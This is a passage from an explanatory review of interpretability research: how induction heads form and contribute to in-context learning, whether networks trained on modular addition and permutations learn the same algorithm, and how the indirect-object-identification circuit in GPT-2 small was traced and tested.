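| First layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 79% | 6% |

They then wrote the circuit into a random model by hand, using a few statistics measured on the trained model but none of its weights. After 30 million words, this model had a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the trained model and 88.4 for the random one. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better.) People therefore understand the circuit well enough to build one that works as well as the original.

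The heads were of little use without the first layer, which the simple account leaves out. To attend to the previous token regardless of what the tokens are, a head needs something in the residual stream that is the same at every position, and the first layer's MLP supplies it. When Fittschen and colleagues set that MLP's output to zero, one head's attention to the previous token fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the head worked normally when they replaced the output with its average.

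### Do they form suddenly?

In the matching game, the model for a long time chose at random between the two labels it had just read. Its accuracy then climbed from 50% to 99.99%. Singh and colleagues investigated the jump by clamping, which fixes some activations throughout training at the values a finished circuit would give them, so the network has to learn only the rest of the circuit.

A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why a jump might occur. Suppose that a circuit has three parts with strengths a, b and c, that it works only as well as their product, and that training minimises

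L = ½(1 − abc)²

Gradient descent then increases a at a rate of (1 − abc)bc. If all three strengths are 0.1, the rate is about 0.01, because improving one part hardly helps while the others are weak. If all three are 0.5, the rate is about 0.22. Progress is therefore very slow at first and speeds up later. If b and c are clamped at 1 and a starts at 0.1, a initially increases at a rate of 0.9 and slows smoothly as it approaches its target, without a jump.

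The real circuit behaved similarly. The change normally took about 200,000 training steps, and clamping only the attention of a previous-token head made little difference to the shape of the change. Clamping the first layer's entire contribution shortened the change to about 75,000 steps, and also clamping the matching of queries to keys left a smooth curve. Singh and colleagues concluded that three parts have to develop together: the previous-token step, the matching, and the copying of the label to the output. When they added more labels to the game, copying took longer to learn and delayed the whole circuit, although earlier work had tended to treat copying as easy. Adding more characters delayed the matching.

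In language models, the timing depends on how people train them. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of training tokens, N, at which induction heads start to form:

N ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

B is the number of texts in each training step and C is their length in tokens. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens, and with 512 such texts it gives about 407 million. Its predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed values in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. If the formula holds generally, the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens that Olsson and colleagues reported reflects their training settings rather than a fixed stage in a model's development.

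How abrupt the change is depends on the text. Aoyama and colleagues found that prefix matching rose more gradually when texts were shorter or contained fewer repeated pairs of tokens. With texts of 16 tokens or fewer, induction heads didn't form at all within a billion tokens. This may help to explain why heads formed gradually in some of the billion-parameter models in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*

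Aoyama and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ezra Edelman and others in which the odds for the next symbol depended only on the current one, and those odds differed between sequences. The models first gave every symbol the same probability. They then based their predictions on how often each symbol had appeared in the sequence, and only later on what had followed the current symbol, as an induction head does. So a model can learn from context in a cruder way before its induction heads form.

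### Do they account for most in-context learning?

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by the fall in loss along a text, whereas most later studies have measured few-shot accuracy.

Crosbie and Shutova tested few-shot accuracy in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores by replacing their outputs with averages, and compared this with removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. In one task, the model read ten labelled examples and then judged whether four letters repeated a pair, as in X H X H. In another, it read 20 examples and sorted pairs of words into four classes, such as a fruit followed by an animal. The labels were meaningless words like "Foo" and "Bar", so the model could learn what they meant only from the prompt.

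| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama, word pairs | 78.3% | 55.2% | 76.5% | 40.8% | 71.4% |
| InternLM2, letters | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2, word pairs | 77.3% | 67.9% | 76.8% | 41.3% | 73.1% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy on letters and 25% on word pairs, so removing about ten of Llama's 1,024 heads eliminated most of what the model had learned about letters from the examples.

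Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. With the top 1% of heads blocked, accuracy on letters was 65.3% for Llama and 72.1% for InternLM2, close to the results of removing those heads. This is good evidence that the heads contribute through induction rather than some other behaviour.

The effect extended to ordinary language tasks. When Llama had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, removing the top 1% of heads cut its gain from ten examples by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. But induction heads did not matter more than random ones for detecting hate speech. Crosbie and Shutova add that their experiments cannot rule out other mechanisms.

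### Heads that represent the task

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with one such mechanism, function-vector heads, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function vector is a vector that represents a task, such as "give the opposite". Two groups, led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel, had found that adding one to a model's activations could make it perform the task without any examples. Yin and Steinhardt used Todd's method to identify the heads that produce these vectors:

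1. Run the model on many prompts with examples of a task, such as "hot: cold, big: small", and average each head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer show the task.
3. Replace one head's output with its average from the first step, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

Few heads ranked in the top 2% for both induction and function vectors, and seven of the models had none. But heads that scored high on one measure usually scored fairly high on the other, so removing the best induction heads also removes some of the function-vector mechanism. To separate the two, Yin and Steinhardt repeated their ablations while protecting the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy by about as much as removing random heads. Removing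 function-vector heads while protecting the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap in favor of function-vector heads grew with model size.

The order was reversed for the fall in loss in models with at least 345 million parameters. Removing induction heads reduced that fall more than removing function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either type had little more effect than removing random heads.

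The two meanings of in-context learning explain much of Yin and Steinhardt's disagreement with Olsson and colleagues, but not their disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova, who also measured few-shot accuracy. Crosbie and Shutova did not protect function-vector heads, so some of the induction heads they removed may also have been function-vector heads. The two studies also used different tasks. Sorting letter patterns under meaningless labels depends on finding similar examples and copying their labels, whereas a model that has recognised "give the opposite" can produce the answer from what it already knows. Yin and Steinhardt protected the heads that do both jobs, which may hide a real contribution from induction.

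The two mechanisms also seem to be related during training. In the Pythia models, which come with snapshots from throughout training, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more abstract mechanism, though they haven't tested this by preventing induction heads from forming. If they are right, induction heads could be important for developing few-shot learning during training, even if the finished model barely needs them.

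Newer work confirms the split and finds that it depends on the training method. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* compares three models: a conventional one with 3 billion parameters, one that started with four layers and grew by duplicating them, and one that runs some of its layers twice. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks and induction heads mattered more for the fall in loss. But the grown and looped models relied more on induction heads for both than the conventional model did. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers.

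### Copying words instead of tokens

Some heads perform a kind of induction that the prefix-matching score can miss. A word such as "waxwing" may consist of several tokens, which an ordinary induction head copies one at a time. Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that copy whole words. They transferred each head's output from a prompt that contained the word earlier to one that did not, and checked whether this made the word's second token more likely even before the model had produced the first. The heads they found, which they call concept induction heads, tend to attend to the end of a word, where models usually store its meaning.

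In Llama-2-7B, removing concept heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at copying nonsense. Removing token-level heads had the opposite effect. With 32 token-level heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied exactly. Two other models behaved similarly, but the results for Pythia were less clear.

Feucht and colleagues also moved activations between a prompt for translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and one for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. When they moved the concept heads' output from the first prompt to the second, the model gave the Chinese for "child". Moving the output of function-vector heads changed the language but not the word. Translation from examples thus seems to need one set of heads for the word and another for the task. The division is not perfect, since in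 both Llama models the strongest concept head was also the strongest function-vector head.

This partly supports Olsson and colleagues' suggestion that induction in large models works on similar meanings as well as identical tokens. But the heads that match similar meanings are mostly different from those the standard test identifies.

### Does more induction mean better learning?

If induction heads drive few-shot learning, encouraging them during training might improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried this with models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They mixed short sequences of random tokens, each repeated once, into the training text and gradually phased them out. They trained all models of the same size with the same amount of computation.

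In the two smaller sizes, strong induction heads appeared in earlier layers than usual. Few-shot results on standard benchmarks hardly changed. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on a set of simple tasks such as capitalising a word. Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer lowered that model's score on these tasks by 19.5%, compared with 14.5% for the model trained with repeated sequences. Removing random heads lowered the scores by 4.0% and 2.6%, respectively.

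Sabry and Belz conclude that training can make a mechanism more visible without making the model depend on it more. Their largest models are a weak test of this, because the one trained on natural text also had higher early induction peaks. The repeated sequences also replaced some natural text, which could have lowered performance for unrelated reasons. Sabry and Belz did not protect function-vector heads, so the 19.5% may overstate the role of induction.

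Attention heads are also only part of the mechanism. *Reading Without a Reader* reports that in the smallest Pythia model, removing the best induction head lowered a score for copying from context by 1.41, while removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16.

On the evidence up to late 2026, these verdicts seem reasonable:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Language models in general contain induction heads | Confirmed for open models of many sizes, mostly by behaviour rather than mechanism |
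| They work by the two-step mechanism | Right in outline for small models, but incomplete without the rest of the first layer |
| They form suddenly | Often true, but the timing and abruptness depend on the training text and settings |
| They account for most in-context learning | Well supported only for the fall in loss in small models without MLPs, and probably false for few-shot learning in larger models |

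## Do networks trained on the same arithmetic learn the same algorithm?

Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence for universality. Arithmetic allows a stricter test, because researchers can train hundreds of small networks on one task, run each on every possible input and compare the results with well-understood mathematics. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the fullest accounts of how a trained transformer works. The task was addition modulo 113, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

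### A network that memorises first

The network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Its input was two numbers and an equals sign, and its task was to predict the answer. The team trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions and tested it on the rest.

The network soon answered every training question correctly, but did badly on the test questions for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data). After about 10,000 epochs, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this delayed generalisation in 2022 and called it grokking. Some researchers then suspected that it happened only in transformers, but others soon found it in other kinds of network, as *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) recounts.

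### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network treats numbers as angles. Let w = 2πk/113, where the whole number k is a frequency. The network does the following for each of a few frequencies:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these values into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
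 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. The output weights give each possible answer c the score
 cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The logit of c is a weighted sum of its scores at the different frequencies. Each score is highest when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, because the angle is then a whole number of turns and its cosine is 1. The third step needs no further nonlinearity, since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the weights can store.

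With a modulus of 7 and k = 1, the number 5 becomes the point (−0.22, −0.97) on a circle and 4 becomes (−0.90, −0.43). The identities combine them into (−0.22, 0.97), which is the point for 2. This is correct, because 5 + 4 = 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The table shows the scores for every possible answer.

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
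| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

A single frequency gives the right answer the highest score, but only by 0.38. With a modulus of 113, the lead shrinks to 0.0015, and the network would have to multiply its scores by about 450 to make the right answer twice as probable as the runner-up. Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so when the network adds the frequencies together, only the right answer gets a high score from all of them. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

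### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

The team first applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the network's weights. Only six frequencies were strong in the embedding, and later parts of the network used five of them. The weights from the MLP neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Scores of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

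For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple expression in sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. When the researchers replaced the neurons' real activations with these expressions, the loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy did not change. The clearest result came from ablating frequencies in the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. The parts of the logits that the explanation leaves out were therefore slightly harming the network's performance.

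The evidence for the second step of the algorithm is weaker. The trigonometric identities require the network to multiply sines by cosines, which a ReLU neuron cannot do directly. Nanda and colleagues found these products in the neurons' outputs but did not fully explain how the neurons produce them. Much of the later dispute is about this step.

### What changed before test accuracy did

A progress measure is a quantity that changes smoothly before an apparently sudden change in behaviour. Nanda and colleagues defined two, based on the five frequencies that the finished network uses. Restricted loss is the loss when only those frequencies are kept in the logits, so it falls as the general method develops. Excluded loss is the loss on the training questions when those frequencies are removed, so it stays low only while the network can use memorised answers.

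| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During the long middle phase, the network comes to depend on the trigonometric method even for questions it had memorised, though this does not show in its accuracy. Test accuracy jumps only when the network also loses its memorised answers, which had been interfering with the trigonometric method. The cause seems to be weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, since the trigonometric method needs smaller weights than memorisation does. The networks did not grok without weight decay or something similar.

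Barez and colleagues report that later work supported this explanation. Vikrant Varma and others treated grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. They correctly predicted that a network could "ungrok", losing its general solution when training continues on too few examples.

Researchers must know a network's final frequencies before they can calculate either measure. They can use the measures to reconstruct how a finished network developed, but Nanda and colleagues could not use them to predict when a new network would grok.

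### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether other networks learn the same method. They trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed so that every head gave both numbers the same weight. Both networks placed the numbers on circles and reached full accuracy, but the researchers concluded that the two networks used different algorithms.

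*The Clock and the Pizza* calls the trigonometric method the clock, because it adds two angles as the hand of a clock does. This method requires multiplication, which the paper attributes to attention. In the network with fixed attention, the paper reports what it calls the pizza algorithm, which averages the two points on the circle to get a point inside it, then determines the answer from that point's direction.

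With a modulus of 7, the pairs 1 + 1 and 4 + 5 both give 2. The average for 1 + 1 is the point for 1, and the average for 4 + 5 lies on the same line through the centre, on the opposite side. Each answer has its own line, and the points nearest to it form two opposite slices. The network can treat opposite directions alike by using absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, so this method needs no multiplication.

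The two methods give answer c different scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the average from the centre. The table compares four sums that all equal 2 modulo 7, using one frequency.

| Sum | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 + 5 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 3 + 6 | 1 | 0.22 |

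If two numbers lie almost opposite each other on the circle, their average is close to the centre and a little noise can put it in the wrong slice. Additional frequencies help, because numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues used several tests to tell the methods apart:

- They kept one circle of the network with fixed attention and compared its logits with both formulas. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula 75%.
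- They measured whether small changes to the two embeddings affect a logit in the same way, as they should if the network only uses their average. The similarity was 0.99 with fixed attention and 0.33 with ordinary attention.
- They measured how little the correct logit depends on a − b, on a scale from 0 to 1. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention partway between fixed and ordinary. As attention became more flexible, the learned algorithm changed quite sharply from pizza to clock, and in wider networks this change happened at a more flexible setting. But these comparisons covered only networks whose embeddings formed nearly perfect circles, which was true of about a third of the one-layer transformers and 6–12% of the deeper ones. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated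 curves, and the researchers left them for later study.

### Two explanations for reordering five objects

A similar dispute arose over a harder task. Five objects can be reordered in 120 ways, and doing two reorderings in a row always has the same effect as doing a single one. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to identify that single reordering from the two. They also trained networks on six related tasks, including modular addition.

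"A Toy Model of Universality" proposed that the networks use representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices has the same effect as combining elements. To combine a and b, a network would look up their matrices, multiply them, and compare the product with the matrix for each possible answer. Modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. In the network the paper studied most closely, the scores that this method predicts explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, although they lay along only two of 120 possible directions. Removing the main matrix product from the neurons' activations raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55.

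Networks that differed only in their random starting weights often learned different representations, and different numbers of them. Chughtai and colleagues found evidence for weak universality, in which networks follow the same general principles, but against strong universality, in which they form the same features and circuits.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup for five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. They found that almost every neuron sorted the reorderings into classes, called cosets, and gave all members of a class nearly the same value. Apart from one very simple case, they found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices.

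One such neuron helps determine whether two reorderings together move the object in place 1 to place 5. If the first moves it to place 3, the pair moves it to place 5 only if the second moves whatever is in place 3 to place 5. Each reordering contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron's input, and the two values cancel exactly when the place where the first puts the object is the place from which the second fills place 5. If the neuron fires, the network can therefore rule out every answer that moves object 1 to place 5. The neuron also does not fire when the total is negative, but a second neuron with the signs reversed fires in those cases. Checking all 25 pairs of starting and ending places is enough to identify any reordering of five objects.

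This explanation implies that the networks should do better with an absolute value in place of the ReLU, because a negative total would no longer look like a match. Stander and colleagues made the change and the loss fell, which the matrix account does not predict. They added that most of the earlier evidence fits the coset explanation equally well.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had correctly described single neurons but not how the neurons work together. In many networks, the matrices rearrange a small, fixed set of vectors, such as the corners of a regular solid. This produces both the representations and the cosets. It also explains why the networks in the 2023 study learned one of two equal-sized representations more often. The more common one needs at least 25 neurons for a complete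 circuit, while the other needs at least 100.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning each into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. A good explanation should let the program do this without trying every input. For 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects, the coset explanation never guaranteed more than 0%. Wu and colleagues' own explanation guaranteed nearly 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the rest, and its program took a third of the time needed to check every input. A guarantee of 0% does not refute an explanation, because the program may set the minimum lower than necessary. But when Wu and colleagues repeated the coset team's interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, the effects were in the same direction as before. Those interventions therefore support the coset explanation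 less than they had seemed to.

### An algorithm that covers all the cases

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza networks follow the same strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how to find a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, it must be 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14. Of these, only 14 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5.

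The theorem cannot split a problem with a prime modulus such as 59 into smaller ones, but networks seem to do something similar with approximate classes. In the example with a modulus of 7, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and frequency 2 gives positive scores to 2, 5 and 6, so only 2 is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets because each set's members are close together on the circle for its frequency. The idea also connects modular addition with the coset circuits for reordering objects, though the researchers did not test the many tasks in between.

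McCracken and colleagues' theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their formula says that four random frequencies give at least an even chance that every wrong answer scores less than 90% as much as the right one. For a modulus of a million, 12 are enough. The trained clock and pizza networks followed this trend closely, but simple networks with one hidden layer and no trained embedding learned every possible frequency. The researchers could not explain why adding an embedding or another layer changes this.

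The main evidence is that almost every first-layer neuron receives an input of the form

cos(wa + s) + cos(wb + t)

where s and t are constants. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves left accuracy unchanged across a wide range of training settings. The idea of approximate cosets adds less than it might seem to, because McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any wave-shaped neuron satisfies their definition. The claims that could have turned out false are that the neurons are wave-shaped and that the number of frequencies grows logarithmically.

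Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, challenged the distinction between clock and pizza. They took one published network of each kind from Zhong and colleagues and examined the inputs to all the first-layer neurons that share a frequency. These inputs should form a circle in a clock, because attention has already added the angles, and a filled disc of averages in a pizza. They formed a disc in both networks, and it accounted for more than 99% of the variance. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results, and the team concluded that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise in ordinary training.

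They also trained a network that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of adding or averaging them. It formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which keeps the two angles separate. Adding the matching coordinates of the two points turns this torus into the disc, so they regard the two shapes as one family.

The two transformers still differ in some ways. With ordinary attention, some first-layer neurons also receive a term that depends on a + b, so attention does a little of the multiplication. The similarity test based on small changes to the embeddings also separates the two groups fairly well. Their distributions were 0.77 apart on a distance measure where 0 means identical. The distances from a network that simply adds the embeddings were 1.28 for fixed attention and 0.98 for ordinary attention. The team's conclusion that the two transformers are very close "under all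 metrics" is therefore too strong.

### What counts as the same algorithm?

Whether the two transformers use the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes.

| Level of description | Comparison of transformers with fixed and ordinary attention |
|---|---|
| Task | Both add correctly |
| Strategy | Both combine evidence from several frequencies |
| First-layer geometry | Both form mostly the same disc |
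| Logits | The correct logit depends on a − b to different degrees |
| Individual weights | The frequencies vary from one training run to another |

McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to a standard search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. They also cite the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels: what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and what physically carries out the solution. They place their algorithm at the first level. That seems wrong, because any two networks that add correctly solve the same problem, and combining approximate classes is a way of solving it.

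Part of the dispute is factual. Zhong and colleagues thought that ordinary attention adds the angles before the MLP, but later measurements show that it mostly doesn't. The central findings of Nanda and colleagues still hold, because they found the summed angles in the neurons' outputs, after the ReLU. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) also reports wave-shaped weights in a network trained by an unusual procedure, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) treats such weights as an established result. The dispute about reordering was also partly factual, since the teams disagreed about whether the networks multiply matrices.

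The remaining disagreement is about which differences matter. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the analysis to modular multiplication. It still describes clock and pizza as two solutions to one task, though it also cites the work that unifies them. The unified description, which is more abstract, helps predict how many frequencies a new network will need. To predict which sums a network is most likely to get wrong, a researcher also needs to know how strongly its logits depend on a − b.

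These results don't show that a language model would add in the same way. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B uses a single base-10 mechanism for ordinary sums and for calculations with months and days of the week, rather than a separate one for each modulus.

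## How was a circuit traced in GPT-2, and has it survived re-testing?

Researchers can test a small modular-addition network on every possible input, but they can't test a language model on every English sentence. Wang and colleagues therefore picked one narrow kind of sentence and traced how GPT-2 small completes it, from the names in the text to the predicted word. The circuit they found became the most studied in any language model, and other groups have since used it to try out new ways of finding and testing circuits.

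### Finding the other name

The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should predict "Mary". The opening clause introduces two names, the main clause repeats one of them, and the answer is the other. Mary is the indirect object of "gave", so the team called the task indirect object identification. They generated sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice, and giving the one that remains.

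The team measured success by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one. This measure ignores anything that raises both logits equally, such as a general tendency to predict a name. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, so the correct name was typically about 35 times as probable as the repeated one (e^3.56 ≈ 35). GPT-2 small gave the correct name the higher probability of the two in 99.3% of the sentences, but that probability averaged only 49% because other words can also come next.

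To ablate a head, the team replaced its output with its average output over sentences like "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". These sentences have the same grammar as the originals, but no name occurs twice, so there is no correct answer. Averaging over the originals would have preserved the information that some name repeats, which the circuit needs.

### Path patching

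Ordinary activation patching measures everything that follows from changing a head. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference directly and another 1 by guiding a later head. Patching it shows a total effect of 3, without separating the two routes. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to measure one route at a time:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on one with three unrelated names, and record every head's output in both runs.
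2. Run the original sentence again, replacing the chosen head's output with the one from the other sentence and holding all other heads at their original outputs.
3. Record what the receiving component, such as a later head's query, gets in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more, give the receiving component the recorded input, and let everything after it respond normally. The change in the logit difference measures the route.

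The routes can pass through MLPs but not through other attention heads. The team worked backwards from the logits, first finding the heads that affect them directly, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. At each stage, they used attention patterns and further experiments to work out what the newly found heads do.

### The circuit from start to finish

The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, "first John" and "second John" refer to the example sentence.

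| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | The word after the first John | Record that the previous word was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Second John | Attend to the first John |
| Induction heads | 4 | Second John | Attend to the word after the first John |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Final "to" | Attend to the second John and steer the name movers away from the first |
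| Name movers | 3 | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Final "to" | Attend to a name and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Final "to" | Copy a name if the name movers are missing |

The S stands for the subject of the main clause, here John. At the second John, an induction head would normally predict "went", the word that followed the first. In this circuit, the induction heads' output unexpectedly helps give the S-inhibition heads the position of the first John.

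The evidence for the name movers is the most direct. On average, 59% of their attention went to the correct name, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit. The team also multiplied the vectors for various names by each head's OV circuit and the unembedding. For all three name movers, the input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

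The negative name movers do the reverse, which makes the model less confident in the right answer. The team speculated that this lower confidence reduces the loss when the model is wrong.

### Where John was, or who John is

S-inhibition heads might steer the name movers away from the name "John" or away from the position of the first "John". To find out which, the team replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on sentences in which the name, the position or both had been changed. The table shows the resulting logit differences.

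| | Original name | Unrelated name | The two names exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | 3.55 | 2.45 | 1.77 |
| Positions exchanged | −0.99 | −1.96 | −3.16 |

Exchanging the positions alone was enough to make the model prefer the wrong name. The results roughly follow a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the swapped one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for the three columns. Position therefore has more than twice the effect of the name.

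The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. When the team patched in outputs from these heads that pointed to the wrong position, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but keeping the positions had less than 8% of that effect. The signal also seems to encode relative position, since adding words at the start of the sentence without changing the distance between the two Johns left the logit difference almost unchanged.

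The circuit thus computes the three-step method in an unexpected way. GPT-2 small crosses out a location more than a name.

### Backup heads and self-repair

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The team called the eight most important of these backup name movers. Four of them resembled name movers even before the removal, two attended equally to both names, and two attended mainly to the repeated name. Both negative name movers also became less negative, and one began to favour the correct name.

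Researchers call this self-repair. The team guessed that it came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them, but did not test this. Makelov, Lange and Nanda note in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that Thomas McGrath and others later reported backup behaviour in large language models, so it isn't unique to this circuit.

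Self-repair can make an important component look unimportant in any ablation study. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference, and other heads compensate by adding 1.8 when it is removed. The difference falls by only 0.2, so the head seems to matter little. A large drop is still good evidence that a component matters, but researchers can't conclude much from a small one. Removing several heads together helps only if the group includes the heads that compensate. Path patching partly avoids the problem because it holds the other heads fixed, so they can't compensate while researchers measure a direct effect.

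Backup heads also make it harder to say which heads belong to a circuit. They contribute little when the model is intact, so a description of normal operation could leave them out, but one that predicts the effects of damage has to include them.

### Three tests of the whole circuit

The team tested the circuit by replacing the output of every attention head outside it with an average. The logit difference was then 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's 3.56. All the MLPs stayed in place, and the model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

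Faithfulness can't reveal a missing duplicate. If a model contains two identical circuits and either is enough, a researcher who finds only one will get a perfect score. The completeness test therefore removes the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit C and the full model M, and compares what is left:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

In the example with two identical circuits, if K is the circuit the researcher found, removing it leaves nothing in C, while M still has a working circuit. The real circuit has too many possible sets to test them all. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced only small differences between C and M. But when the team searched for the worst sets, adding one head at a time, they found differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could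 not explain them.

The minimality test checks whether each head matters when some others are removed. Every head passed, but the test was lenient, since some heads changed the result by only about 1% of the full model's logit difference.

The same study shows that faithfulness alone doesn't establish that a circuit is complete. The team built a simpler 13-head circuit with no backup or negative name movers and fewer duplicate-token and induction heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit. Removing whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, but the search for the worst sets found about equally large failures in both circuits.

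### How much does the score depend on the test?

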